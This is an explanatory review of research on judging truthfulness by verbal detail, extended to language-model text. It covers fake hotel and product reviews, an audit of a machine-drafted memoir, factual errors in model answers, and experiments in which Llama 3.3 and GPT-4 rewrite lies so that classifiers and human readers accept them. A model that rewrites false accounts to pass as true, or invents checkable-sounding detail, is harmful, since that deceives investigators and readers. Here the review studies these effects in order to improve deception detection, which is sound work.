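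To get a figure closer to practical use, Verschuere and colleagues averaged everyone's ratings of each alibi, found the best cut-off in one study and applied it to the other. Ratings of detail classified 65% to 67% of the alibis correctly, ratings of checkability 69% to 70%, and unguided ratings 50% to 52%. The difference between checkability and detail amounts to only two or three alibis out of 64.

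Adding more judges doesn't show whether the method works on other statements. The true and false alibis among these 64 also differed somewhat more in checkable details than those in the full set of 72 (d = 0.69, against 0.50). Study 4 therefore used German interview transcripts about a different task. Truth tellers had walked to a bus stop to look for a woman called Michelle, and liars only pretended they had. Among 192 participants, those who rated detail again separated true from false accounts (d = 0.75), and those who judged truthfulness did not (d = 0.01).

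Two other studies tested possible explanations. In Study 5, telling people that their ratings of detail would be used to catch liars made hardly any difference (d = 0.97 when told, 1.02 when not), so knowing the purpose did not bring back whatever habits mislead unguided judges. In Study 7, people watched twelve videos and rated either how detailed each account was or how much the speaker looked away. Ratings of detail separated the true accounts from the false ones (d = 1.73), but ratings of looking away barely did (d = 0.21), so concentrating on a single cue is not enough if the cue is a poor one.

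### How judges can be swayed by detail and still guess

Unguided judges do no better than chance, which is surprising if people trust detailed accounts and true alibis are more detailed. One reason is that judges also rely on other impressions. Verschuere and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people rated statements on eleven cues before deciding whether they were true. These judges correctly rated the true statements as more detailed, but their final decisions were no better than chance.

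Unguided judges, who are not told which cues to use, often say that they use detail. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) found in the experiments in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* that more than half of unguided judges named detail among their cues. In a later experiment by the same team, unguided judges rated their reliance on detail at about 7 out of 10 but classified only 57% of statements correctly.

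People also disagree about whether detail is a sign of truth or of lying. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people whether liars give more or less detail than truth tellers. Thirty-five percent said less, 37% said more and 27% said there was no difference. If people acted on these beliefs, detail would make some of them trust a statement and others doubt it, so a group's average accuracy could be at chance even though detail strongly influenced its members. Hartwig and Bond's results suggest that people tend to trust detailed statements more, whatever they say about detail, although beliefs like these could still weaken the tendency.

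When judges are told to rate only detail, their other impressions no longer count and they all treat detail as a sign of truth. In the lens model, this pushes cue use (how closely judgments follow detail) towards 1, so accuracy depends almost entirely on cue validity (how well detail distinguishes true statements from false ones).

That may also explain why the method did better than Hartwig and Bond would have expected. Their validity of 0.20 is an average over many kinds of lie, and alibis are an unusually favourable case. Lob and colleagues cite a pooled effect of d = 0.94 for checkable details in alibis, which corresponds to a validity of about 0.43. A judge who relies only on detail can benefit from this much more than one who gives detail modest weight alongside cues such as a baby face or a competent-sounding voice. But where detail is a poor sign of truth, a judge who follows the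 instruction has no other cues to use.

### Six or more out of ten means true

For Study 6, Verschuere and colleagues added a rule for turning a detail rating into a decision about whether to believe a particular person. An interviewer could apply it on the spot by rating the account from 0 to 10 for detail and treating it as true if it scored six or more.

Researchers sent 23 students to look for a good place to study on campus and 21 to steal an exam, which meant finding a key in one building, opening a mailbox in another and leaving the exam in a third. All 44 then claimed to have been looking for a study place. The thieves had a short description of the innocent task. Everyone had ten minutes to prepare and knew that their statement would be checked for verifiability. An interviewer who didn't know who was guilty encouraged each student to talk for up to ten minutes and then rated the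 account.

The rule correctly classified 91% of the true accounts and 67% of the lies. That corresponds to 21 of the 23 truth tellers and 14 of the 21 liars, so seven liars gave accounts detailed enough to pass. That gives a detailed account a likelihood ratio of

(21/23) / (7/21) ≈ 2.7

Multiplying the odds that an account is true by the ratio gives the new odds. If the odds were even beforehand, they become 2.7 to 1, a 73% chance that the account is true. A low score is more informative. Only two truth tellers scored below six, compared with 14 liars, so with even odds beforehand, an account that scores that low has about an 88% chance of being false.

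The calculation depends as much on the liars as on the truth tellers. Suppose that true accounts reach six as often as they did in the experiment, but that false accounts become more detailed:

| False accounts that reach six | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an account scoring six or more is true | Chance that an account scoring below six is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (as in Study 6) | 2.7 | 73% | 88% |
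| 50% | 1.8 | 65% | 85% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 57% | 78% |
| 91% (as often as true ones) | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the rule is useless because it accepts 91% of both true and false accounts, so even odds stay even. Testing it only on true accounts would not reveal the problem. If false accounts were more detailed than true ones, the ratio would fall below 1 and a detailed account would be more likely false than true. Which row describes language models depends on how detailed their wrong answers are compared with their right ones.

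Forty-four people are too few to estimate even the first row precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 1.5 to 5.1, so the 73% could reasonably be anything from 60% to 84%. If three more liars had passed the test, the ratio would have fallen to 1.9. The study was also exploratory, with no registered predictions, and only four interviewers rated the accounts. They knew some of the students were lying, and an interviewer who already finds someone convincing may rate the account as more detailed.

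In Study 9, people read the first 30% of the transcripts of the same interviews and applied the six-out-of-ten rule. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 79% for the interviewers. The readers had less information, so the gap doesn't show that the interviewers' ratings were biased, but 66% is probably a safer guide to what an outsider could achieve.

### One cue or several

In Studies 8 and 9, Verschuere and colleagues had some judges rate only how detailed each statement was, while others also rated three more cues, including how much emotion it contained and whether it mentioned unexpected complications. All the judges then decided whether each statement was true. Those who rated only detail were right more often in both studies, 58.9% of the time compared with 54.3% in Study 8, and 66.4% compared with 59.1% in Study 9.

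Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of cues. In Study 8, the researchers told the several-cue group that truth tellers more often admit to gaps in memory, but trained coders found no such difference in these transcripts. For Study 9, they replaced that cue with a better one. But they also gave the single-cue group a clear cut-off, the six-out-of-ten rule, while the other group still had to work out how to turn four ratings into a decision.

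A replication with 549 people helps to separate the two. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, tested three groups side by side:

| Instructions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Rate detail, then apply the six-out-of-ten rule | 67.0% |
| Rate four cues, then decide | 64.2% |
| Rate detail, then decide | 62.4% |

As in Study 9, judges with the explicit rule did better than judges with several cues. But the advantage was under three percentage points, and the effect size fell from 0.48 to 0.20. The Bayes factor, which measures how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than another, was only 1.23, where 1 would favour neither. Study 8 did not replicate. Without the rule, judges who rated only detail did slightly worse than those who rated four cues, and the data were about 17 times more likely if the single cue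 gave no advantage than if it did.

The cut-off therefore seems to help more than ignoring the other cues does. That makes sense if people who rate an account 6 out of 10 for detail don't know whether 6 is a lot. The idea that extra cues necessarily confuse people looks much less plausible, since judges given four cues were right 64% of the time, well above the 54% average for unguided judges across hundreds of studies.

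Using several cues can also work well when a statistical formula combines them. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, pooled 144 groups of speakers and found that formulas based on two or more cues detected lies with nearly 70% accuracy, which is about as good as the best single-cue results from readers. The main advantage of using detail alone is that a person can do it in about a minute without a formula.

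### Watching the speaker

Most of these judges read text, but a police officer usually sees the suspect. Lob and colleagues tested whether a speaker's behaviour distracts people from the detail in an account. In their first experiment, 109 people either read twelve of the Study 6 interviews or watched them on video. Those who rated detail and applied the cut-off were right 60.9% of the time, against 52.6% for unguided judges. The researchers found no clear difference between text and video.

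The second experiment used videos chosen to mislead. Many people think liars avoid eye contact, so Lob and colleagues picked truth tellers who looked away 80% of the time and liars who did so only 29% of the time. In a comparison set, liars and truth tellers looked away about equally often. Eighty-eight students each judged eight videos from one set or the other:

| Videos | Rated detail, then applied the cut-off | Unguided |
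|---|---|---|
| Gaze did not differ | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| Gaze was misleading | 59.5% | 56.8% |

The advantage of rating detail almost disappeared with the misleading videos. Participants followed the cut-off in 97% of their decisions, so their ratings of detail must have changed, rather than participants abandoning the rule and judging by gaze. Lob and colleagues conclude from this and a third experiment with 144 people that the method is not fully immune to misleading behaviour.

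Gaze may have affected the ratings, with people who looked shifty seeming to give less detailed accounts. But the two sets of videos also differed in how detailed the lies were. The original interviewers had rated the true and false accounts 7.0 and 3.0 for detail in the comparison set, but 6.5 and 4.5 in the misleading set. The misleading set's lies were also much longer, averaging about 470 words compared with 262. Judges would have done worse on this set even without seeing the speakers, because its true and false accounts differed less in detail.

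The unguided judges' results support this second explanation. They could use eye contact, so misleading gaze should have lowered their accuracy at least as much, yet they scored 57% on both sets. The groups had only about twenty people each, so gaze may still have had a modest effect. But much of the fall from 83.5% to 59.5% could have come from pairing the truth tellers with more talkative liars.

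## Personal accounts written or rewritten by a language model

The liars in these experiments had to invent their own details, usually in about ten minutes. A liar can now ask a language model to invent them. The model's first-person accounts show whether text written without experience still differs from truthful accounts when inventing detail takes almost no effort.

### Reviews of hotels where the writer never stayed

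Researchers began with hotel reviews because a suitable collection already existed. In 2011 a team at Cornell University gathered 400 real TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and recruited 400 people to write one fake review each. According to Science News' *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit*, people who tried to pick out the genuine reviews did little better than chance, while a combination of two computer methods was right nearly 90% of the time.

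*To Err Is AI!* (2024) lists some differences between fake and genuine hotel reviews. Genuine reviews use more concrete and sensory language and give more specific spatial details, such as the size of a bathroom. Fake reviews are more emotional and refer more to things outside the hotel, such as the writer's husband or business trip. Reality monitoring would predict roughly this pattern for people who never saw the room.

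Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023), in *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, compared 1,200 hotel reviews, some written by ChatGPT and some by people. ChatGPT's reviews were more emotional, like the fake reviews written by people. They were also more formal, more descriptive and harder to read. Software correctly distinguished model text from human text 66% to 86% of the time.

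"More descriptive" here means more adjectives, which don't necessarily add checkable detail. *I Slept Like a Baby* (Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023) quotes an example ChatGPT review that calls the room spacious and clean and the bed comfortable, and says the guest slept like a baby every night. A hotel manager couldn't check any of that against records.

Giorgi and colleagues had ChatGPT write 400 reviews of the same Chicago hotels. Software estimated thirteen traits of each review's writer from the wording, including age, empathy and aspects of personality. On most traits, ChatGPT's reviews differed less from one another than human reviews did. A program using all thirteen traits separated ChatGPT's reviews from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.966, compared with 0.678 for separating human fakes from genuine reviews. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a random pair, one review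 of each kind, in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5.

Every ChatGPT review in the comparison was both false and machine-written, so the 0.966 may reflect only the machine's style, not the lack of a real stay. The 0.678 comes from comparing true and false texts that were all written by people, which suggests that falsity alone is much harder to detect. To separate the effects of style and falsity, researchers would need reviews that a model wrote from a real guest's notes. In a further trial, reviews by the newer GPT-4 were closer to human ones on many of the traits, so the difference in style was already shrinking.

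*MAiDE-up* (Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea, 2024) compared 10,000 real reviews from Booking.com with 10,000 by GPT-4, in ten languages. GPT-4 used more adjectives in eight of the languages. It wrote more about service, comfort and rooms, while guests wrote more about reception, bathrooms and showers. GPT-4 also named cities more often in English, but the researchers had given it the name of the city, so this doesn't show that it added specific detail of its own. In a small sample printed in the paper, a real guest praises a receptionist called Mr. Omar, whose existence the hotel could confirm, while GPT-4 praises "extremely helpful" staff. This contrast suggests that real reviews may contain more checkable detail, but nobody counted such details across the whole collection.

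The 10,000 fake reviews cost between $250 and $300 to produce, or about three cents each, so effort can't explain why GPT-4 didn't invent a named person like Mr. Omar.

### Product reviews that readers could not tell apart

The early reviews were generated with simple prompts. By 2025 researchers were asking models to imitate the habits of real reviewers, and the remaining differences between generated and real reviews became hard to find.

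Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, first studied thousands of real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then had OpenAI's o1 model write reviews in the same manner, including a casual tone, occasional mistakes and hints of remembered use. They showed 25 of these and 25 real reviews to 288 British adults, who classified 50.8% correctly. The participants accepted 65.8% of the real reviews as real, but also 64.2% of the fakes. That gives a verdict of "real" a likelihood ratio of

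0.658 / 0.642 ≈ 1.02,

so it tells us almost nothing. Seven language models that judged the same reviews did no better, with accuracies between 36% and 50%.

The fake reviews had the surface signs of experience. They averaged 2.3 past-tense verbs each, compared with 2.0 in the real reviews, and 2.6 first-person pronouns, compared with 1.4. They were also longer, averaging 66 words compared with 36. None of the measured differences was statistically significant, but with 25 reviews of each kind, even large differences could go undetected.

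The participants' strategy was to distrust praise. The higher a review's star rating, the more often they called it fake. Their accuracy therefore fell with star rating for real reviews (correlation −0.72) and rose with it for fake ones (0.75), and they often mistook negative fakes for real reviews.

The model was also given each product's description, features and price, so it could mention a correct feature without having owned the product. People can do this too. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) notes that fake reviews are commonly assumed to lack detail, but that fakes written by experts are highly informative. The argument from memory works best for details that only someone who was there would know, which don't include a product's features.

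There is some evidence that readers still find something lacking in model-written reviews. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, found that restaurant reviews on Yelp and product reviews on Amazon scored lower on perceived quality when software detected AI use in them. The pattern held when they followed the same reviewers over time, and it came from reviewers without an expert badge. But software presumably detects clumsier AI use most easily, so readers may have disliked these reviews anyway.

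### Invented memories with real names in them

Nobody can say which details in an anonymous hotel review are true. With a memoir, the subject's own records make this possible.

In 2025 the writer Heather Renze used OpenAI's models to draft a book with 366 short entries, one for each day of a leap year and each built around a scene from her life. The models had a template, two sample entries containing personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her memoirs or other records. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, then reports a check of every scene against those records:

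| Result of the check | Entries |
|---|---|
| The records confirm the scene | 12 |
| Real people, employers or places, but an invented scene | 227 |
| No connection to the records | 108 |
| The records contradict the scene | 19 |

Nearly all of the 12 confirmed scenes were public facts about her career or stories she had told in public for years. The recurring false claims included children she does not have, ocean sailing and a car accident in adulthood.

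The largest group matters most here because many of its details would pass a check. Someone who called the employer or looked up the city would find that both were real, and might then believe a scene that never happened. Human liars also borrow details from their own lives, as Loconte and Kleinberg found, but they at least know which details they borrowed.

These figures are less reliable than they look. A language model assigned the verdicts, and Renze herself ruled on only four points. Other raters who checked samples of the entries agreed that hardly any scenes could be confirmed, but the share they put in the largest group ranged from 43% to 82%. Some of the unconfirmed scenes may also have happened without leaving a record. The audit also covers only one person's life, and that person conducted it.

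As a remedy, Renze also tried giving a model excerpts from the records before it wrote. The share of scenes that failed the check fell to 83%, whereas newer models had failed on every scene under the original conditions. Access to something like a memory helped, although most of the scenes still had nothing to confirm them.

### Making lies look true and truths look false

A liar may only need a model to rewrite an existing account, and researchers have compared models with people on that task.

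*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) used short accounts of personal events from an older collection. Some people had described something that happened to them, while others had read a brief summary of such an event and written about it as if it were their own. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell the two kinds apart, and it sorted 78% of new accounts correctly.

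Next, online participants and Llama 3.3, a freely available model from Meta, tried to reverse the classifier's verdict by rewriting accounts without changing their meaning. Each had up to ten tries per account and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one. The researchers used only accounts that the classifier had got right with at least 80% confidence. After exclusions, they had results for 223 people and 278 accounts rewritten by Llama:

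| Outcome within ten tries | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that the classifier then labelled true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that the classifier then labelled false | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People were about equally good in both directions, while Llama was excellent in one and very poor in the other. With lies, Llama also needed fewer tries to reach its best result, 2.4 on average compared with 4.2 for people. It stayed closer to the original story, too. Independent readers found that many of the human rewrites had drifted from the original, and the researchers discarded the 70 worst.

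Two other models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, showed the same imbalance in preliminary runs, though it was milder in Qwen 3. All three models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so newer models may be able to make truths look false, and presumably they can still make lies look true.

### How much plain rewriting does

Llama's rewrites could make lies pass as true even without instructions to deceive. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning lies or a classifier, 35.4% of the lies were labelled true after one rewrite. When the aim was to deceive, the figure for the first try was 53.8%. Asking Llama only to tidy up a false story was therefore about two-thirds as successful as a deliberate first attempt at deception.

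Paraphrasing lowered the classifier's confidence by 32 percentage points for the lies but by only about one point for the true accounts. Extreme scores tend to fall back towards the average when anything is changed, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers had selected both sets for extreme scores by the same rule. Rewriting by Llama moved texts towards a "true" classification in particular.

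Suppose liars have their accounts rewritten and honest people leave theirs alone. In this selected set, the classifier labelled every original truth correctly, so the likelihood ratio for a "true" label is 1 divided by the share of rewritten lies that pass:

| How liars rewrite | Lies labelled true | Likelihood ratio of a "true" label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain paraphrase, one try | 35.4% | 2.8 |
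| Llama, trying to deceive, first try | 53.8% | 1.9 |
| A person, up to ten tries | 52.7% | 1.9 |
| Llama, up to ten tries | 90.6% | 1.1 |

Without rewriting, none of these lies would have passed. The rewriting in the first row requires nothing special, but the rewriting in the last row requires a liar to consult the classifier repeatedly, which a suspect or an insurance customer usually can't do.

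Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training for helpful and honest answers leaves a model with no usable sense of how deception sounds, so it falls back on sounding truthful. They didn't test this, but one way to do so would be to compare the model with the same model before preference training. A simpler explanation for much of the result would be that Llama's ordinary polished style happens to resemble what this classifier learned to label true. That can't explain all of it, because asking for deception raised the success rate with lies by 18 percentage points.

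The classifier also may not have learned to recognize true accounts in general. On four other collections, including the Chicago hotel reviews, its accuracy was between 51% and 59%. A rewrite that it labels "true" may therefore only resemble the true accounts in this collection.

A simple program distinguished Llama's rewrites from the originals without error in the test set. As with the hotel reviews, though, the program detected the machine's style, which will also appear in an honest person's account if they ask a model for help with grammar.

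### A higher reality-monitoring score with fewer dates

To see how the rewrites worked, Pfründer and colleagues used software to score each text for reality monitoring. The score adds the percentages of words about the senses, about place, time and movement, and about emotion, then subtracts the percentage of words about thinking. In theory, accounts of real experiences should score higher.

People raised the score by 0.81 when they made lies look true and lowered it by 2.96 when they made truths look false. Llama raised it in both cases, by 2.26 and 2.57 respectively. People evidently have a usable idea of what lies sound like, even though many answer wrongly when researchers ask them directly. The classifier's feedback may have helped them, but Llama had the same feedback.

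It would be easy to conclude that Llama added the kind of detail that real memories contain. The components of the score show otherwise. Pfründer and colleagues don't list the change in emotion words, but it follows from the others:

| Component | Average change in Llama's rewrites (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sensory words | +0.6 |
| Words for place, time and movement | −2.1 |
| Emotion words (calculated) | +2.1 |
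| Thinking words, which count against the score | −1.8 |
| Whole score | +2.4 |

Llama's rewrites had fewer words about where and when things happened. Their score went up mostly because they were more emotional and contained less reasoning. In the hotel reviews, emotional language was a sign that a review was fake.

None of these words need be checkable in any case. "Savoring" is a sensory word, and nobody can look it up. The supplement to the study comes closer to checkable detail with a count of the different people, places, times and quantities that each text mentions:

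| Average change per account | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Places | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Times and dates | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| Quantities | +0.02 | −0.21 |
| Total | −0.31 | −0.91 |

On average, Llama removed nearly one such detail from each account, most often a time or date. One of the lies describes a day out with a niece. In the original, the writer picks her up at about nine and eats waffles at a restaurant called Pine State Biscuit. The human version kept both details. Llama kept the restaurant but dropped the time, and added a line about creating "lasting memories".

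The software's count only approximates the coding that trained people do, since it would include "Monday" whether or not a witness could say what happened that day. The averages for Llama also combine lies and truths. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that its lies passed because they contained more checkable detail, so the classifier must have been responding to something else.

A judge who counted names and dates might therefore have been misled less by these rewrites than the classifier was, but perhaps not by much, because the true accounts lost details too. Across both kinds of rewriter, true accounts lost an average of about one named detail and lies lost about 0.4. If honest people also have their statements polished, that may remove some of the difference in detail that the verifiability approach relies on.

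### When the model knows that readers look for detail

All of this concerns a classifier. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, had put rewritten lies from the same collection in front of human readers. Some readers rated how truthful each account was. Others rated only how detailed it was, as in the use-the-best experiments. GPT-4 models rewrote the lies, and the true accounts stayed as they were. In the table, a positive effect size means that true accounts got the higher ratings:

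| Version of the lies | Rated for truthfulness (d) | Rated for detail (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Rewritten to seem truthful, with no further guidance | −0.25 | 0.21 |
| Rewritten to mislead a simple classifier | not tested | 0.36 |
| Rewritten for readers who trust detail | not tested | −0.04 |

Readers did no better than chance at telling true accounts from lies when the lies were in their original form. After a language model rewrote the lies, readers believed them more than the true accounts. Polishing alone was enough to produce this effect, and the rewritten lies were on average about 100 words shorter than the true accounts.

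Rating detail worked on the original accounts, with a modest effect size of 0.30. The effect sizes here compare whole accounts, so 0.30 should be compared with the 0.49 for trained coders rather than the 1.11 for individual judges. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that unguided rewriting made the method ineffective, because the effect size after rewriting, 0.21, was no longer statistically significant. But 0.21 is too close to 0.30 to show that rewriting changed anything.

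The last two rows differ much more, and significantly. People who rated detail could still tell lies from truths when the model aimed at a classifier, but not when it aimed at readers who take detail as a sign of truth. In the second case, the lies averaged 6.93 out of 10 for detail and the true accounts 6.87, although the lies were about a third shorter. Part of the change came from lower ratings for the true accounts. The same accounts had averaged 7.07 when they appeared alongside the other set of lies, perhaps because readers rate an account partly by comparing it with those around it.

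This helps to explain how Llama could do so well against its classifier while removing dates. Fooling a program and seeming detailed to a person are different tasks, and a rewrite may succeed at only one. Nobody asked readers to rate Llama's rewrites for detail, so we don't know whether readers would have been fooled too.

Kleinberg and colleagues also had the model add only details that nobody could check, which is the compromise liars themselves make. In one account, it added a serene lake, moonlight and a drawer of faded brochures to a log cabin in Italy. The results are unclear. The paper gives an effect of 0.09 for the difference in rated detail between truths and lies, which would mean that the additions had worked, but its average ratings (6.37 for truths and 5.99 for lies) imply an effect of about 0.23. If the averages are right, the additions did little to close the gap between truths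 and lies.

The stolen-exam experiments did not settle whether detail still exposes liars who know that it makes them more believable. When a language model rewrote the accounts, detail did not expose the liars. None of these experiments included the equivalent test for checkable detail, in which a model would fill false accounts with named companions, times and receipts, and someone would then try to confirm them.

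## Facts in model answers checked one by one

Researchers who study personal accounts rarely know which details are true, because no archive records when someone picked up a niece. Public facts in a model's answer, such as a botanist's birth year, are easier to check. Researchers have now checked very large numbers of them, so they can test whether checkable detail is a sign of truth in model answers, as researchers did with suspects' statements in the alibi studies.

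### Splitting an answer into single facts

The usual method comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which divided each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked every one against Wikipedia. Suppose a model writes: "Clara Venn, born in Leeds in 1931, was an English botanist who wrote three books on mosses." That sentence contains about six facts: her birthplace, birth year, nationality and profession, the number of books and their subject. If Wikipedia supports four of the six, the sentence scores 67%.

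The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. One group of annotators split the answers into facts, starting from a language model's draft. A second group labelled each fact as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. The annotation cost about $4 per biography.

| System | Requests declined | Facts per answer | Facts that Wikipedia supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 26 | 42.5% |
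| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 35 | 58.3% |
| Perplexity AI, with web search | 9.3% | 41 | 71.5% |

All three systems are years out of date, so their scores matter less now than the pattern of their errors. The share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from about 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. So a model does have something like a better memory of some facts than of others, which is one of the conditions for detail to be a sign of truth. But when ChatGPT answered a request about one of the rarest people, it still wrote a detailed biography, and Wikipedia didn't support most of the details.

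Models can also get a fact wrong when the correct information is in their training text. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) traced false statements back to the text that models had learned from. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was often in that text.

Facts near the end of a biography were also wrong more often than facts near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies tend to open with facts that many texts repeat, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake can lead to later ones. For example, a model that gets Clara Venn's profession wrong will probably then get her books wrong too.

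An unsupported fact may still be true. The annotators looked only at Wikipedia, so a true detail that Wikipedia omits could count against the model. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts and found that three were annotators' mistakes, typically because the person's own page didn't mention the detail. Wikipedia presumably leaves out small, precise details most often, so the method may make them look somewhat less reliable than they are.

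### Numbers, dates and names

*FActScore* gives every fact equal weight, whether it is a nationality or an exact date. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of detail models get wrong, as a first step in building HaluCheck, a test of whether models can spot false statements. The English data were the *HALoGEN* biographies, written by 14 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. For the Chinese data, the researchers had a set of models describe 90 subjects from Chinese Wikipedia, split equally between obscure, moderately popular and very popular ones.

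Software then picked out the names, dates and numbers in each atomic fact. The error rate for dates, for instance, is the share of all dates that appeared in a false fact. Error rates were especially high for numbers and dates, and notable for people and manufactured objects.

Numbers and dates in model answers are among the easiest details to look up, but also among the most likely to be wrong. This makes it difficult to judge model answers the way we judge a suspect's alibi, in which a time on a card receipt is a good sign.

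The measure is rough, though, because it counts every name in a false fact, including correct names. If a model writes that Clara Venn wrote three books and she wrote two, the error counts against both "three" and "Clara Venn". The error rate for people must therefore partly reflect mistakes about them rather than mistakes in their names.

It also compares kinds of detail only with one another. A vague statement such as "she loved plants from an early age" contains no name, date or number, so it doesn't enter the calculation. The result shows that numbers are riskier than most other specifics, but not that specific statements are riskier than vague ones. Numbers may be riskier partly because there are many possible birth years and only a few likely nationalities.

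People get numbers wrong too. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Of these, 79 concerned numbers and 121 concerned single words, most often names. These counts can't be converted to error rates, because nobody counted the numbers and names the newspaper got right.

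The journalists made different kinds of mistakes from the models. Twenty-six of the journalists' 79 number errors involved the wrong unit or the wrong number of digits, such as two tons instead of 20,000. Iwamoto and colleagues then examined 620 false model answers from two existing collections and found almost no errors of this sort. Most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones. Researchers had deliberately induced the errors in one of the collections, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, readers are less likely to notice a model's wrong number than a journalist's, because the model's is usually about the right size.

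### Details that nobody asked for

Many false details appear in answers that are otherwise correct. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) put 4,000 questions about Islam, history, science and geography to Fanar, a small Arabic model, and had experts mark the exact words that were wrong. One question was which chapter of the Quran has two places where the reader should prostrate. The model correctly named Surat al-Hajj and added that the places were verses 18 and 29, but the second is verse 77. The question did not require verse numbers, and the answer would have been entirely correct without them.

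One of the 22 types of error in this study is the "over-specific addition", a detail more precise than the evidence allows. It need not involve an invented source or event. For example, an answer might date a battle to "the morning of 4 April" when the records only place it in spring. Bekhouche and colleagues give no separate figure for this type, but they group it with unsupported claims and misattributed sources, and together these made up 27% of the marked errors. Plain contradictions, such as a wrong name or date, made up 59%. *HalluScore* (2026), another set of Arabic questions, has a category for answers that address the main question but add fabricated facts.

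Errors in the Arabic answers also varied with length. Overall, 45% of the answers contained at least one error. The likelihood ratios in the last column follow from the published rates.

| Length of answer | Share with an error | Likelihood ratio for being error-free |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 words | 20% | 3.2 |
| 6 to 15 words | 34% | 1.6 |
| 16 to 30 words | 59% | 0.6 |
| 31 to 60 words | 51% | 0.8 |
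| More than 60 words | 56% | 0.6 |

For this model, a longer answer was a sign of error, so someone who trusted its long answers more than its short ones would have judged their accuracy worse than someone who ignored length.

Length is an imperfect measure of detail, however, because a sixty-word answer can contain less detail than a five-word answer that gives a full name and a date. Difficult questions could also lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. The error rate was 78% for questions of more than 20 words and about 40% for questions of up to 10 words.

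### How errors add up

Even a very reliable writer will make a mistake somewhere in a long enough list of facts. If each fact has the same chance p of being right, and an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, then the chance that all n facts are right is p multiplied by itself n times:

| Number of facts | All right, if each is right 95% of the time | All right, if each is right 99% of the time |
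|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% |

Thirty facts is not an extreme case, since ChatGPT's biographies contained 35 on average.

In real answers, errors come in clusters, so the table is too pessimistic. The *FActScore* data give a way to see this. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts. If errors had fallen independently, the share of sentences mixing supported and unsupported facts would have been about

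1 − 0.58^4.4 − 0.42^4.4 ≈ 0.89.

The actual share was 40%. Sentences vary in how many facts they contain, which explains some of the gap, but the rest must come from errors clustering in the same biographies. The less information a model has about a person, the more of the biography it gets wrong.

When errors cluster in a few answers, many more answers can be entirely right. Suppose that 90 out of 100 answers contain no errors and that half the facts in the other ten are wrong. Across all the answers, 95% of facts are right, as in the table, but 90% of the answers are entirely right instead of 21%. The Arabic data also suggest clustering. If errors accumulated steadily with length, the rate for answers of 6 to 15 words would imply that more than 70% of answers three or four times as long contain an error, but the observed figure was 51%.

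Adding a detail to an answer can't make it more likely that everything in the answer is right, no matter how the errors cluster. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge as if it could, a mistake known as the conjunction effect or conjunction fallacy. In one of their experiments, people rated a flood in North America that drowned more than a thousand people as less likely than an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. Whenever the earthquake caused the flood, the flood would also have happened, so the earthquake and flood together can't be more likely than the flood alone.

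The arithmetic applies to the whole answer and doesn't imply that a detailed answer is more likely to be wrong about its main point. The wrong verse number did not make Surat al-Hajj the wrong chapter. If a model wrote more details when it had better information, its detailed answers could contain more small mistakes and still answer the reader's question correctly more often. Whether detail is a sign of a correct answer therefore depends largely on how much detail a model gives when its information is poor.

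### Why a model offers an exact date

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best freely available models, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

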